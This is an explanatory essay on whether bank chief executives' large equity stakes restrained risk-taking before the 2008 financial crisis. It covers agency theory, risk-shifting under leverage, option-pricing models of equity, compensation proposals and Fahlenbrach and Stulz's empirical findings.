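# Executive equity stakes and risk-taking before the 2008 financial crisis

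## Bank executives' shareholdings and the belief that owners are careful

The financial crisis of 2007–2008 began with losses on American mortgages and ended with the failure, sale or public rescue of many large banks. A good number of those banks had chief executives who were large shareholders. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) reports that James Cayne of Bear Stearns and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers each had an equity stake (shares, restricted shares and stock options in their own company) worth roughly a billion dollars at the end of 2006. Neither bank lasted to the end of 2008. These cases seem to contradict the widespread belief that people are careful when they have "skin in the game", meaning that they are exposed to the losses their own decisions may cause. Whether the belief is wrong about banks is harder to settle than these two cases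 suggest, because of how banks raise money and pay their managers.

### Borrowed money and who bears the losses

A bank's assets are mostly loans and securities. It funds a small part of them with equity, which is money that shareholders have put into the business or left there, and the rest with deposits, bonds and short-term loans from other financial firms. Leverage is the extent to which borrowed money funds the assets. Fahlenbrach and Stulz, two finance economists, assembled a sample of 98 large US banks with total assets of $12.3 trillion at the end of 2006. Tangible common equity, which leaves out items such as goodwill that a bank cannot sell in an emergency, averaged 6.7% of tangible assets. A bank at that average had about $15 of assets for every dollar of shareholders' money, so a fall of about 7% in the value of its assets would have wiped out the shareholders. The banks were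 nonetheless strong by the regulators' measure, the Tier 1 ratio, which compares a bank's core capital with its assets, weighted by how risky the rules take them to be. The ratio averaged 9.7%, and even the weakest bank, at 5.73%, was well above the required minimum of 4%.

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose their shares but do not owe the company's remaining debts. If the average bank, with 6.7 dollars of equity for every hundred dollars of assets, loses a tenth of its assets, shareholders lose the 6.7 dollars and lenders lose the other 3.3. Jensen and Meckling (1976) pointed out in *Theory of the Firm* that limited liability moves the basic risk to creditors rather than removing it, and that creditors can ask for a higher interest rate in return.

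Insured depositors have little reason to care how much risk their bank takes. If the bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US government agency, repays them up to a limit, which in 2006 was generally $100,000 per depositor at each bank. Banks pay premiums for this insurance, but when a bank's premium does not reflect its own risk, the insurance subsidizes risk-taking. Economists describe the guarantee as a put option, a right to sell assets at a fixed price, which is worth more when the value of the assets can vary more widely. Investment banks such as Bear Stearns and Lehman did not finance themselves mainly with insured deposits, and most of their lenders could at best hope for a rescue.

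### Salary, bonus, shares and options

Banks paid executives in forms that differed in when the money arrived and whether it could later be lost. A salary is fixed. A cash bonus depends on the year's results but cannot fall below zero, so an executive loses no more of it in a disastrous year than in a poor one. Employees may not sell restricted shares until vesting, the point at which shares or options granted as pay become theirs to keep. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a price fixed in advance, called the exercise price. If that price is $100, the option brings in $50 when the share trades at $150 and nothing when it trades at $90 or $10, since the holder doesn't have to exercise it. An option therefore rewards large swings more than a share does, although Fahlenbrach and Stulz note that the two behave much alike once the share price is far above the exercise price.

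In their sample, the average chief executive earned $7.8 million in 2006 and the median one $2.5 million. Salary made up less than a tenth of the average. The cash bonus averaged 2.8 times salary, but the median was 0.9, so only a minority received very large bonuses. About 40% of the annual bonus came in equity that would not vest for several years. This is evidence against the view that bankers depended on each year's cash, though the same economists concede that a bonus that cannot fall below zero can tempt an executive to take risks that serve neither the shareholders nor the safety of the bank.

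Deferral and clawbacks also affect how long an executive remains exposed. Deferral means paying part of a bonus years later, for example in restricted shares. A clawback takes back pay already received when results turn bad. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2009) reported in *Bankers had cashed in before the music stopped* that Bear Stearns and Lehman let their executives keep past bonuses even after the profits behind them had reversed. Once shares have vested, the holder can usually cash out by selling them, or by exercising options and selling the resulting shares. An executive may therefore hold a large stake on any given day and still have moved much of their earlier wealth out of the bank's reach.

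### Serving shareholders and avoiding ruin

The belief that owners are careful goes back at least to Adam Smith. Jensen and Meckling open their paper with a passage in which he complains that company directors, as managers "rather of other people's money than of their own", watch over it negligently. Jensen and Meckling added a mechanism. An owner-manager who holds the whole company and spends a dollar of its money on a needlessly grand office bears the full cost himself. If he sells 5% of the shares to outsiders, the same dollar costs him 95 cents. In general, a manager with a fraction α of the shares pays α for each dollar he wastes, so he has less reason to avoid waste as his stake shrinks. Jensen and Meckling thought the greater problem was probably that he would also put less effort into finding profitable new ventures.

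They called the resulting losses agency costs. These consist of what owners spend on watching the manager, what the manager spends on guaranteeing good conduct, and the losses that remain despite both. Buyers of the shares foresee the waste and pay less, so the original owner bears the cost. It follows that giving managers a larger ownership stake would reduce these losses.

Their model described an entrepreneur selling part of his own firm and left large companies with scattered shareholders for later work. Jensen and Murphy (1990), in *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives*, studied those companies. Counting pay, options, shareholdings and the risk of dismissal, they estimated that a chief executive's wealth changed by $3.25 for every $1,000 that shareholders gained or lost. Most chief executives owned a trivial part of the company. According to Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of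 Michael C. Jensen*, the charge that they were paid like bureaucrats became famous, and Jensen and Murphy argued for tying their wealth to the share price. *Are CEOs Really Paid Like Bureaucrats?* disputed the measurement. It used fifteen years of data on the largest US firms, counted changes in the value of shares and options that executives already held, and reported a very strong link between pay and performance. On the eve of the crisis, the median bank chief in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample gained about $10 for every $1,000 that shareholders gained, from shares and options alone, which was well above Jensen and Murphy's estimate.

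Jensen still held to the principle after the crisis had begun. "Skin in the game is important. You bet," he told The New York Times (2007) in September. By then he wanted chief executives to pay for their options, so that they would have their own money to lose. Kevin Murphy has since explained that his and Jensen's 1990 advice assumed that the share price reflects the long-run value of what managers do today. He concedes that when investors overvalue a company, it is difficult to design pay that gives an executive with a fortune in its shares any reason to correct the overvaluation.

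The claim that managers who own shares serve shareholders better often comes with a stronger one, but it does not imply that these managers will avoid ruining the company. *Theory of the Firm* explains why. Jensen and Meckling observed that nobody will lend $100 million to a firm whose owner has put in $10,000, because that owner would have a strong incentive to try ventures with a huge payoff and very little chance of success. They compared him to a poker player who has borrowed his chips and can lose only a small sum of his own.

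A bank with $93 of debt for every $100 of assets is a milder version of the same thing. Let it choose between a safe plan, which leaves the assets at 100, and a risky one, which gives an even chance of 112 or 84. (The figures are an illustration, and leave out interest.)

| | Safe plan | Risky plan, good outcome | Risky plan, bad outcome | Risky plan, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the bank's assets | 100 | 112 | 84 | 98 |
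| Lenders receive | 93 | 93 | 84 | 88.5 |
| Shareholders keep | 7 | 19 | 0 | 9.5 |

The risky plan destroys value on average and bankrupts the bank half the time. Shareholders are still better off with it, by 2.5. Jensen and Meckling give the general rule, in which V is the value of the firm, B the lenders' claim, S the shareholders' claim, and 1 and 2 mark the safe and the risky plan:

S₂ − S₁ = (B₁ − B₂) − (V₁ − V₂)

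The shareholders' gain equals the lenders' loss minus the loss to the firm as a whole, here 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. Shareholders therefore gain from a gamble whenever the lenders lose more than the firm does. This is risk-shifting, or taking risks whose gains go to shareholders while creditors or the public bear part of the losses.

If the manager of this bank owns 10% of it instead of 1%, a wasted dollar costs him ten cents instead of one, so he will waste less. But his expected gain from the gamble is also ten times as large, so the same shares that discourage him from spending on grand offices give him more reason to take it. He may still refuse if he dreads losing most of what he owns, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz allow that a large holding could make a chief executive averse to risk and leverage. Whether he does refuse depends on his temperament and the rest of his wealth, which are not part of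 the argument for giving managers shares.

Jensen and Meckling expected lenders to protect themselves against owners' temptation to take risks with borrowed money. Lenders could pay less for bonds or write conditions into loans, though no contract could cover every decision unless the lenders ran the firm themselves. Insured depositors have much less reason to protect themselves, so it is awkward to apply to banks the theory's reassuring claim that share ownership makes managers more careful while ignoring this temptation.

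### From the subprime losses to TARP

The first losses came in 2007 on subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit records) and on the securities banks had built from them. That summer, two Bear Stearns hedge funds that had invested heavily in these securities collapsed. In August, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds whose holdings it said it could no longer value, and banks grew wary of lending to one another. By the end of the year, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup had written off billions of dollars and their chief executives had left.

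In March 2008 lenders stopped renewing their short-term loans to Bear Stearns. On 16 March JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy it, with support from the US Federal Reserve, for a small fraction of its share price a year earlier. Lehman found no buyer and filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. On 3 October Congress passed, and President Bush signed, the law that created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which could spend up to $700 billion. The Treasury had proposed to buy bad mortgage assets, but it soon began to put capital directly into banks. Of the 95 banks for which Fahlenbrach and Stulz had complete pay data, 77 were still listed in December 2008. Other firms had bought twelve, and six had left the stock exchange because they went bankrupt or broke its listing rules.

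### The quarrel over pay in 2009

Bank executives' pay became a public matter once the banks had taken public money. Posner (2009), in *Are American CEOs Overpaid*, recorded the government's decision to cap salaries at $500,000 for senior executives of firms that took bailouts from then on. In May the Princeton economist Alan Blinder made the best-known case against bankers' pay in a newspaper article, *Crazy Compensation and the Crisis* (2009), which called perverse incentives one of the most fundamental causes of the disaster. He argued that a trader who wins a large bet becomes very rich, while one who loses merely gets no bonus, and that top executives face much the same bet, with a golden parachute if they lose. The next day a Baseline Scenario blog post, *The Importance of Compensation* (2009), agreed with him about the cause, from junior traders up to chief executives, but doubted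 his remedy. On the same day Truth on the Market's *Revisionist corporate governance* (2009) called Blinder's premise "problematic, incomplete and revisionist".

The answer that caught on was simpler and pointed to how much the executives themselves had lost. Limited Modified Hangout's *Bank Pay and the Financial Crisis* (2009) denied there was any evidence for the pay theory, and reasoned that chief executives who held many times their annual pay in their banks' stock would have been risking their own ruin. In August, Stulz had drawn a more precise conclusion from an early version of his work with Fahlenbrach. His *Bank CEO incentives and the credit crisis* held that the data made it implausible to blame the crisis on misaligned interests between chief executives and shareholders.

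That may well be right, but in the example above, the manager and shareholders agree completely, at the lenders' expense. Evidence that executives shared their shareholders' interests would answer Blinder's complaint about golden parachutes, but not his other complaint, that executives were betting other people's money.

In December, Bebchuk and two colleagues at Harvard Law School challenged the reply on different grounds. The losses at Bear Stearns and Lehman were real, they wrote, but the top executives had taken out so much cash in earlier years that they made money overall across the decade. They granted that people who still held so many shares at the end could not have expected a collapse soon, and that failure to see the risks might explain everything. Both sets of figures can be correct, because the two groups were partly measuring different things. Fahlenbrach and Stulz examined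 what chief executives stood to lose at the end of 2006 and whether they sold afterwards, while Bebchuk and his co-authors added up what a handful of executives had received since 2000.

### Four explanations

The fortunes that bank executives lost show how their banks' risks turned out, but not how those risks looked beforehand or who wanted to take them. Those questions have to be settled with other evidence. The answers matter to anyone who plans to rely on personal stakes in another industry, such as at frontier AI companies (the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models), because the rival accounts of the crisis disagree about whether a stake restrains the person who holds it.

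According to the mistaken-belief explanation, executives took ruinous risks because they did not see them. Their shareholdings would then have offered no protection, since people do not avoid dangers they don't believe in. Fahlenbrach and Stulz lean toward this explanation because chief executives neither sold nor hedged their shares as the crisis approached. If they are right, one would expect bankers to have been careless with their private money too.

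The cash-out explanation is the one Bebchuk and his co-authors take seriously: executives gained from short-term results because they could sell shares and keep bonuses before the losses came. It assumes only that executives were willing to raise the odds of a large loss at some uncertain date, not that they foresaw the collapse. If it is right, executives could sell their stakes too easily, and longer vesting or a clawback would help.

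If executives were risk-shifting, longer vesting might not help. They would have been acting in the interests of shareholders in highly leveraged companies, and the remedy would be to fund banks with more equity or make bankers answerable for the debts. Fahlenbrach and Stulz cite one sign of risk-shifting from before the crisis. Other researchers had found that, after deregulation, the link between chief executives' pay and performance strengthened most at banks with little capital, and they attributed this to mispriced deposit insurance.

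According to the shareholder-demand explanation, investors wanted banks to take risks, and boards hired and paid managers to take them. A chief executive who privately doubted the mortgage business might have expanded in it anyway, for fear of losing his job if growth disappointed investors. Executives could therefore hold large stakes in a bank that took large risks without one having caused the other. Comparisons of banks by their executives' shareholdings have to account for this possibility.

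## Theory: when a larger stake makes an owner more or less cautious

Option pricing theory gives Jensen and Meckling's point about borrowed money an exact form. One can use it to calculate when shareholders gain from risk, and then ask whether an executive with a large block of the shares would want that risk.

### Shares as an option on the bank's assets

Merton (1973), in *On the pricing of corporate debt*, considered a firm that owes its lenders a single sum D on a fixed date. (The Journal of Finance published the paper in 1974.) If the firm pays, shareholders keep whatever is left. If it cannot pay, the lenders take it over and the shareholders get nothing. When the assets are worth A on that date:

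Shareholders receive max(A − D, 0)

Lenders receive min(A, D) = D − max(D − A, 0)

The first line is also the payoff of a call option. Shareholders in effect hold a right to buy the firm's assets from the lenders for D, and they let it lapse if the assets are worth less than D. The second line describes a safe loan minus a put option. Merton explained the second line to Mitchell (2004), in *Model Mind*, by imagining a risky bond with a full government guarantee. The bond and the guarantee together make a risk-free bond, so the risky bond alone is a risk-free bond minus the guarantee. A lender to a risky firm is therefore also insuring its assets. At a bank with insured deposits, the FDIC provides much of that insurance.

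Fischer Black and Myron Scholes had found how to price options, and Merton credits them with applying the method to corporate debt as well. The value of the shares today is

E = A₀·N(d₁) − D·e^(−rT)·N(d₂)

where d₁ = [ln(A₀/D) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T. Here A₀ is the value of the assets today, r the safe interest rate, T the number of years until the debt is due, and σ the volatility of the assets, meaning the standard deviation of their yearly percentage change. N(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below d.

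Suppose a bank has assets worth $100bn and must repay $95bn in a year, and the interest rate is zero. The formula values its equity at about $5.4bn if volatility is 5% and about $6.9bn if volatility is 10%. The assets are worth $100bn in both cases, so the extra $1.5bn comes from the lenders. If the bank owes only $50bn, the same rise in volatility barely changes the value of the shares, because the assets almost never fall below what the bank owes.

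### A gamble that usually pays

The formula compares assets of equal value and different risk, whereas a bad gamble also lowers what the assets are worth on average. Let the same bank choose between two plans. The safe plan takes its assets to $102bn for certain. The risky plan takes them to $105bn with probability 0.9 and to $60bn with probability 0.1. (The figures here and below are invented, and leave out interest.)

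| Expected value, $bn | Safe plan | Risky plan | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 102 | 100.5 | −1.5 |
| Lenders, if owed 95 | 95 | 91.5 | −3.5 |
| Shareholders, if the debt is 95 | 7 | 9 | +2 |
| Lenders, if owed 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Shareholders, if the debt is 50 | 52 | 50.5 | −1.5 |

The risky plan lowers total expected value by $1.5bn. With $95bn of debt, it still raises the expected value of equity from $7bn to $9bn, because creditors' expected payoff falls by $3.5bn. With $50bn of debt, shareholders bear the whole loss, so they prefer the safe plan.

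Shareholders would prefer the risky plan until the bank's debt fell to $75bn, when equity would fund a quarter of its assets. Doubling equity from $5bn to $10bn would not be enough, because shareholders would still expect $13.5bn from the risky plan and $12bn from the safe one. With debt at $95bn, they would also accept much worse odds. They gain from the risky plan if its chance of success is above 70%, and near that limit the plan destroys more than $10bn of value on average.

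This gamble pays off more often than an even bet. Nine times out of ten the reckless bank reports better results than the careful one, and outsiders who judge it by those results will think it well run.

### What the executive has outside the bank

A shareholder with many investments can accept a one-in-ten chance of ruin at a single bank, but a chief executive with most of his fortune there may not. Economists model his caution with a utility function, often the logarithm of wealth, under which each doubling of wealth is worth the same to him and losing everything is intolerable.

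Let him own 1% of the shares and have w million dollars elsewhere. The safe plan makes his stake worth $70m, and the risky plan makes it worth $100m or nothing. He prefers the safe plan if

ln(w + 70) > 0.9·ln(w + 100) + 0.1·ln(w)

If the owner has $1m of other wealth, the risky plan is worth as much to him as a certain $64m. The safe plan would leave him with $71m, so he chooses the safe plan. If he has $50m of other wealth, the risky plan is worth as much to him as a certain $134m. The safe plan would leave him with only $120m, so he chooses the risky one. He switches to the risky plan once his other wealth reaches a level between $3m and $4m.

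Under this utility function, whether an executive gambles depends only on the ratio of his other wealth to his stake. An executive with $10m elsewhere gambles if he owns 1% of the bank but refuses if he owns 5%. So a large owner can be careful even at a bank with $95bn of debt, provided that the stake is most of his wealth.

Small changes can remove this restraint, though. If the executive with $1m elsewhere sells one share in twenty for $3.5m, he will prefer the gamble, even though he keeps 95% of his stake. A $2m severance payment if the bank fails would also change his mind, and would cost shareholders very little compared with the $2bn they expect to gain. Even without extra money, he would take the risky plan if he put the chance of disaster at 7% when it was really 10%.

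The exact thresholds depend on how strongly the executive dislikes losses. One with a stronger dislike, whose utility is −1/wealth, would switch only when he had $35m outside the bank. Company filings do not show an executive's utility function or list his houses and private savings. Comparing banks by the size of the chief executive's stake therefore leaves out his wealth outside the bank, on which the theory depends.

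An executive's ability to sell shares also matters if the share price responds to good results before the risk becomes visible. Suppose investors cannot see the risk and value the executive's stake at $100m after the risky plan's first good year. If he can sell half of it then, he keeps $50m whatever happens later, so he will gamble even if his other wealth is only $1m. However, Fahlenbrach and Stulz point out that if the share price reflects long-run value, as Jensen and Murphy had assumed, an executive who sacrifices long-run value immediately lowers the value of his own shares. The cash-out explanation therefore works only if investors misjudge the bank or executives collect bonuses on profits that later vanish.

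### Options on top of shares

The same argument applies to the stock options that boards grant executives. Researchers on pay describe an executive's holdings by two numbers. Delta, his dollar incentive, is the change in his wealth when the share price rises by 1%. Vega is the change in his wealth when the volatility of the share price rises by one percentage point while the price stays the same. An option has both delta and vega, whereas a share has only delta. An option's vega is small when the share price is far above the exercise price.

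An executive with zero vega can still gain from risk. Shares in an indebted bank are an option on its assets, so a riskier plan can raise the share price, and the executive benefits through delta. A study that used only vega to identify dangerous incentives would miss this one.

Ross (2004), in *Compensation, Incentives, and the Duality of Risk Aversion and Riskiness*, proved that no pay schedule makes every risk-averse person more willing to take risks. Options therefore need not make executives bolder, despite the common assumption that they do. Ross separated three effects of an option grant. Its payoff curves upward, which favours risk. It also makes the holder richer, and people's attitude to risk changes with their wealth. Finally, it magnifies the effect of share price movements on the holder's wealth, which can make the holder more cautious.

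In this example, an executive choosing between the two plans has $2m outside the bank and 0.2% of its shares. The board may add options on another 1%. A 1% stake is worth $70m under the safe plan and either $100m or nothing under the risky one. The last column gives the certain sum that an executive with logarithmic utility would value as highly as the risky plan.

| His wealth, $m | Safe plan | Risky plan, good outcome | Risky plan, bad outcome | Certain sum equal to the risky plan |
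|---|---|---|---|---|
| No options | 16 | 22 | 2 | 17.3 |
| Options that cost $50m to exercise | 36 | 72 | 2 | 50.3 |
| Options that cost $7m to exercise | 79 | 115 | 2 | 76.7 |

Without options, the executive narrowly prefers the gamble. Options with the high exercise price greatly strengthen that preference, because he would lose most of their value by choosing the safe plan. Options with the low exercise price turn him against the gamble, because they behave almost like shares and the safe plan now gives him a fortune he would hate to lose.

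Shareholders may have good reason to want more risk-taking. An executive whose wealth is all in one company may refuse ventures that are worth their risk, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz acknowledge that if shares make him too conservative, some vega brings his choices closer to what shareholders want. Dittmann, Yu and Zhang (2017), in *How Important Are Risk-Taking Incentives in Executive Compensation?*, modeled the contract that shareholders should offer a risk-averse chief executive when they want both effort and risk-taking from him, and found that the best one protects him from losses in bad outcomes. Fitted to data on 1,707 chief executives, their model explained actual contracts much better than one that left out risk-taking. Such protection may be harmless at a firm with little debt, but at a bank it removes the fear that made the executive in the example careful.

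The evidence on banks' use of options before the crisis is also mixed. Fahlenbrach and Stulz cite Mehran and Rosenberg, who found that banks granting more options had more volatile assets but borrowed less.

### Pay that counts the creditors' losses

If shares reward an executive for taking risks whose losses fall on creditors, a board or a regulator could make his pay depend on those losses too. John, Saunders and Senbet (2000), in *A Theory of Bank Regulation and Management Compensation*, proposed to do this through the price of deposit insurance. They argued that rules on bank capital may fail to control risk, which the 1998 version of the paper attributed to banks' high leverage. They proposed that the insurer instead base each bank's premium on how it pays its top managers. If insured depositors had supplied the $95bn in the example above, a bank whose pay contract would lead its chief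 executive to choose the risky plan would owe $3.5bn more in premiums. Its shareholders would then expect $5.5bn from that plan instead of $9bn. Because the safe plan would give them $7bn, they would choose a contract that made him careful. In the paper's model, the owners choose pay that leads managers to maximise the value of the whole bank.

Under the proposal, the insurer has the difficult task of working out from a pay contract what risks the executive will take. Bolton, Mehran and Shapiro (2015), in *Executive Compensation and Risk Taking*, instead rely on traders' judgement. They use the credit default swap (CDS) spread, which is the yearly price of insuring a company's debt against default. A high spread means that traders think default is likely, or expect lenders to recover little.

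In their model, the chief executive chooses q, the probability of a very good result and also of a very bad one, so a higher q means more risk. If lenders could see q, they would charge more interest for a higher q, and shareholders would want a moderate level. When lenders cannot see q, they set the interest rate for the risk they expect, and shareholders pay no extra interest for any risk added after that.

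Shareholders still have an incentive to take the risky plan when lenders anticipate it. In the two-plan example, lenders who expect the risky plan will require a promised repayment of about $98.9bn to recover $95bn on average. With that larger debt, shareholders expect $5.5bn from the risky plan and only $3.1bn from the safe one, so they choose the risky plan. They would have been better off with the safe plan and a debt of $95bn, but lenders would not have believed a promise to choose the safe plan. Shares alone do not help the executive keep such a promise, because he has the same reasons to break it as any other shareholder.

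Bolton and colleagues would pay him

w + s_E × (share price) + s_D × (benchmark spread − actual CDS spread)

where w is a fixed wage, and s_E and s_D are the weights on shares and on the spread. They derive a simple rule for the weights. With R for the interest rate on the debt at the right level of risk, s_D/s_E should equal 1 + R, the amount that the bank has promised to repay on each dollar borrowed. The spread, multiplied by the promised repayment, equals the creditors' expected loss, so the rule charges the executive the same fraction of that loss as he receives of the equity. In the example, 1% of the equity is worth $70m under the safe plan and an expected $90m under the risky one. Take 1% of the creditors' expected loss away from the second figure, and $55m remains. Even an executive with no fear of loss now prefers the safe plan.

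Pensions and deferred pay could also reduce some risk-shifting. Economists call them inside debt because a bankrupt company may not pay them in full. An executive with a large pension at stake therefore shares some of the creditors' worries. Bolton and colleagues prefer tying pay to the CDS spread because the spread is a market price and the bank need not hold back the money for years. In their model, deferring shares does not reduce risk-shifting, since it leaves the executive with the same claim on the bank at a later date.

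Banks might not adopt such pay unprompted. Shareholders could agree to it, borrow cheaply, and quietly rewrite the contract afterwards. If an insurer has fixed its premium in advance, shareholders would prefer the extra risk even if they could commit to the original contract. The 2011 version of the paper adds a case in which trusting lenders charge too little and lose money when the bank takes more risk than they expected. In each case, Bolton and colleagues conclude that a regulator has to step in. IESE Insight describes a later proposal by Eufinger and Gill, under which regulators would change a bank's capital requirement whenever the bank changed its managers' pay.

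Bolton and colleagues also tested whether traders expect inside debt to make executives more cautious. From early 2007 American companies had to disclose executives' pensions and deferred pay, and the researchers tracked the CDS spreads of 27 banks on the day of disclosure and the day after. Spreads fell more, relative to those of other financial firms, where the chief executive had more inside debt compared with his equity. At banks with above-median deferred pay, the fall was larger than at the rest by 2.6% of the spread. Spreads at large institutions then averaged about 20 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), so the difference was roughly half a basis point. Pensions had no significant effect on their own, and the sample was too small to control for other differences between the banks. The test also measured traders' expectations of executives rather than the executives' actual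 behaviour.

Those low spreads are a problem for the proposal. The paper reports that the market value of 18 large institutions' equity, relative to their assets, began to fall at the end of 2006, but their CDS spreads did not react until the second quarter of 2007. A year later the average spread had risen from about 20 to 280 basis points. Pay tied to the spread would have cut bonuses in 2008, and Bolton and colleagues count the capital banks would have kept as an advantage. But such pay could hardly have discouraged the loans and purchases of 2005 and 2006, when traders saw little danger. Nor would the spread have warned any executives who failed to see the risk, since the traders who set it had missed the risk too.

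### What each explanation predicts

*Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform* (Bhagat and Bolton, 2011) treated poor incentives and unforeseen risk as rival explanations for the crisis and compared them with what executives at 14 large institutions earned and traded. The theory suggests when such comparisons can distinguish between the two explanations.

The size of executives' stakes is weak evidence for choosing among these explanations. A finding that banks did worse when their executives held larger stakes would fit risk-shifting. It would also fit mistaken belief, if the most confident executives kept the most shares. Shareholder demand could explain it too, because *Yesterday's Heroes* (Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman, 2015) argues that risky firms may have to pay managers more for holding risky shares. Share sales are more informative, but an executive who kept his shares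 until the end may have missed the danger or may have thought the gamble worth taking.

A banker's private investments are better evidence of whether he knew the risks he was taking, because a banker who knowingly gambled with creditors' money had no reason to be careless with his own. A change in the law that makes bankers liable for more of their bank's debts offers another test, because it increases their potential losses without changing what they know about the risks.

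| Explanation | Executives' holdings | Sales of their shares | Private investments | Effect of wider liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief | Large stakes give little protection, since their owners see no danger | No unusual selling before the losses | As exposed to the same dangers as other people's, or more so | Small, unless the threat makes bankers examine risks more closely |
| Cash-out | Stakes that executives can sell soon encourage risk; stakes they must keep restrain it | Large, regular sales and bonuses in the good years, without a rush at the end | Wealth moves into assets that would survive the bank's failure | Less risk, if the law can reach money already taken out |
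| Risk-shifting | Larger stakes go with more risk at highly leveraged banks, unless the stake is most of the owner's wealth | No special pattern, since the gamble is worth taking for those who hold on | More careful than the bank's own investments | A clear fall in risk, greatest at banks with little equity |
| Shareholder demand | Stakes and risk go together because risky banks grant more equity, even if stakes do not cause risk | Sales to spread wealth, where boards allow them | No firm prediction; managers who doubted the strategy would be careful | Less risk if shareholders are liable; if only managers are, boards may pay them more to accept it |

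## Did banks whose chief executives owned more do better in the crisis?

Fahlenbrach and Stulz found, in a 2011 study in the Journal of Financial Economics, that banks whose chief executives had more invested in them did no better in the crisis than other banks, and by one measure did considerably worse. If people are careful when their own money is at stake, these banks should have done better.

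### The banks and the largest holders

Fahlenbrach and Stulz began with 132 American financial firms from a commercial database of executive pay and removed fund managers, pure stockbrokers and others that were not mainly lenders. The remaining 98 ranged from regional banks with about $2 billion in assets to the largest in the country, and included the Wall Street investment banks. The median firm had $15.5 billion in assets. None had made a loss in 2006. Three had recently changed their chief executive and did not report his holdings, which left 95 with complete data.

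At the end of 2006 the median chief executive had an equity stake worth $35.6 million, about eight times his pay for the year. The average was $87.5 million, because 21 of them held more than $100 million each. The five largest holders were:

| Chief executive | Company | Equity stake, end of 2006 | What became of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Cayne | Bear Stearns | $1,062m | JPMorgan Chase bought it in 2008 |
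| Richard Fuld | Lehman Brothers | $911.5m | Filed for bankruptcy in September 2008 |
| Stan O'Neal | Merrill Lynch | $349m | Agreed in September 2008 to sell itself to Bank of America |
| Angelo Mozilo | Countrywide Financial | $320.9m | Bank of America bought it in 2008 |
| Robert Glickman | Corus Bankshares | $281.1m | Its bank failed in September 2009 |

These are the extremes, and a fair comparison has to include the other ninety. Most chief executives could have held much less. Many companies required them to own shares worth three to five times their salary, but the median chief executive's stake was worth more than 25 times his salary. Most of that value was in shares and vested options that he could have turned into cash. The size of a stake therefore reflected what an executive thought of his bank as well as how the board had paid him.

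### How the comparison worked

Fahlenbrach and Stulz's main measure was the dollar incentive, the amount a chief executive gained when the share price rose 1%. The median was $468,000. They also measured the percentage of the bank that the executive owned, counting each option as the fraction of a share that it behaves like, and the median was 1.0%. In addition, they recorded each executive's cash bonus as a multiple of his salary, and his vega, which is his gain from higher volatility.

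They compared these figures with three results. The first was the return from holding the bank's shares from 1 July 2007 to 31 December 2008. If a bank disappeared, they counted whatever its shareholders had received as cash, so that failed banks stayed in the comparison. They stopped at the end of 2008 because fear of nationalization affected bank shares early the next year. The other two results were return on equity and return on assets, which are the bank's profits from the third quarter of 2007 to the third quarter of 2008 divided by its equity or its assets in mid-2007.

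Banks differ in more than their chief executives' holdings, so the economists used regressions, which estimate how a result varies with one characteristic while others stay the same. They controlled for each bank's market value, earlier performance, and book-to-market ratio (the accounting value of its equity divided by its market value). Some regressions also controlled for the Tier 1 capital ratio. These covered only banks that take deposits, because investment banks did not report that ratio.

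### Lower returns where the dollar incentive was larger

Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that a dollar incentive one standard deviation higher was associated with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower and a return on equity 10.5 points lower. Because they used the logarithm of the incentive, an increase of one standard deviation means an incentive about 4.7 times as large.

| Change for one standard deviation more in the dollar incentive, in percentage points | All banks | Without investment banks |
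|---|---|---|
| Share return, July 2007 to December 2008 | −9.6 (significant at 10%) | −12.2 (significant at 5%) |
| Return on equity | −10.5 (significant at 5%) | −11.2 (significant at 5%) |
| Return on assets | −0.8 (significant at 10%) | −1.1 (significant at 5%) |

The estimates are rough. For share returns across all banks, the usual margin of error runs from almost no difference to about 19 points. Even the end near zero doesn't support the idea that larger dollar incentives made banks safer for their shareholders. The pattern also appears when investment banks are excluded, so it was not due to Bear Stearns and Lehman alone.

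Percentage ownership had no significant relation to share returns, although the estimate was again negative. This result differs from the one for the dollar incentive because the two sets of regressions treated options differently. Both controlled for the bank's market value, and the dollar incentive is simply 1% of the chief executive's share of that value. With the dollar incentive, the economists also held constant the number of dollars an executive would gain from higher volatility. They were therefore comparing executives with different exposure to the share price but the same exposure to volatility, who differ mostly in how many shares they hold, not how many options. With percentage ownership, they held constant the gain from volatility as a percentage of the stake, so they were comparing smaller and larger stakes with roughly the same mix of shares and options.

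The published coefficients fit this explanation. Adding the coefficient on the dollar incentive (−0.062) to the one on the dollar gain from volatility (0.025) gives −0.037, close to the coefficient of −0.036 on percentage ownership. A stake 4.7 times as large was therefore associated with returns about 5.5 points lower, given the same mix of shares and options and the same bank market value. The margin of error runs from 15 points lower to 4 points higher. The 9.6-point figure is therefore not an estimate of the effect of simply owning more of the bank. A small benefit from ownership remains possible, though among deposit-taking banks a higher ownership percentage was associated with a significantly lower return on equity.

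Banks with more capital also did better. Among deposit-taking banks, each additional percentage point on the Tier 1 ratio was associated with share returns 3.8 percentage points higher. The ratio had a standard deviation of two points, so a one-standard-deviation increase was associated with returns about 7.6 points higher. This difference was similar in size to the shortfall associated with a large dollar incentive.

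### Bonuses and options

Bonuses and options, which Alan Blinder and other critics had blamed, do not appear to explain why some banks did worse. Banks that paid large cash bonuses relative to salary had lower returns, but this relation disappeared once Fahlenbrach and Stulz controlled for market value and the book-to-market ratio. Banks whose chief executives stood to gain more from volatility through their options did not perform worse on any of the three measures.

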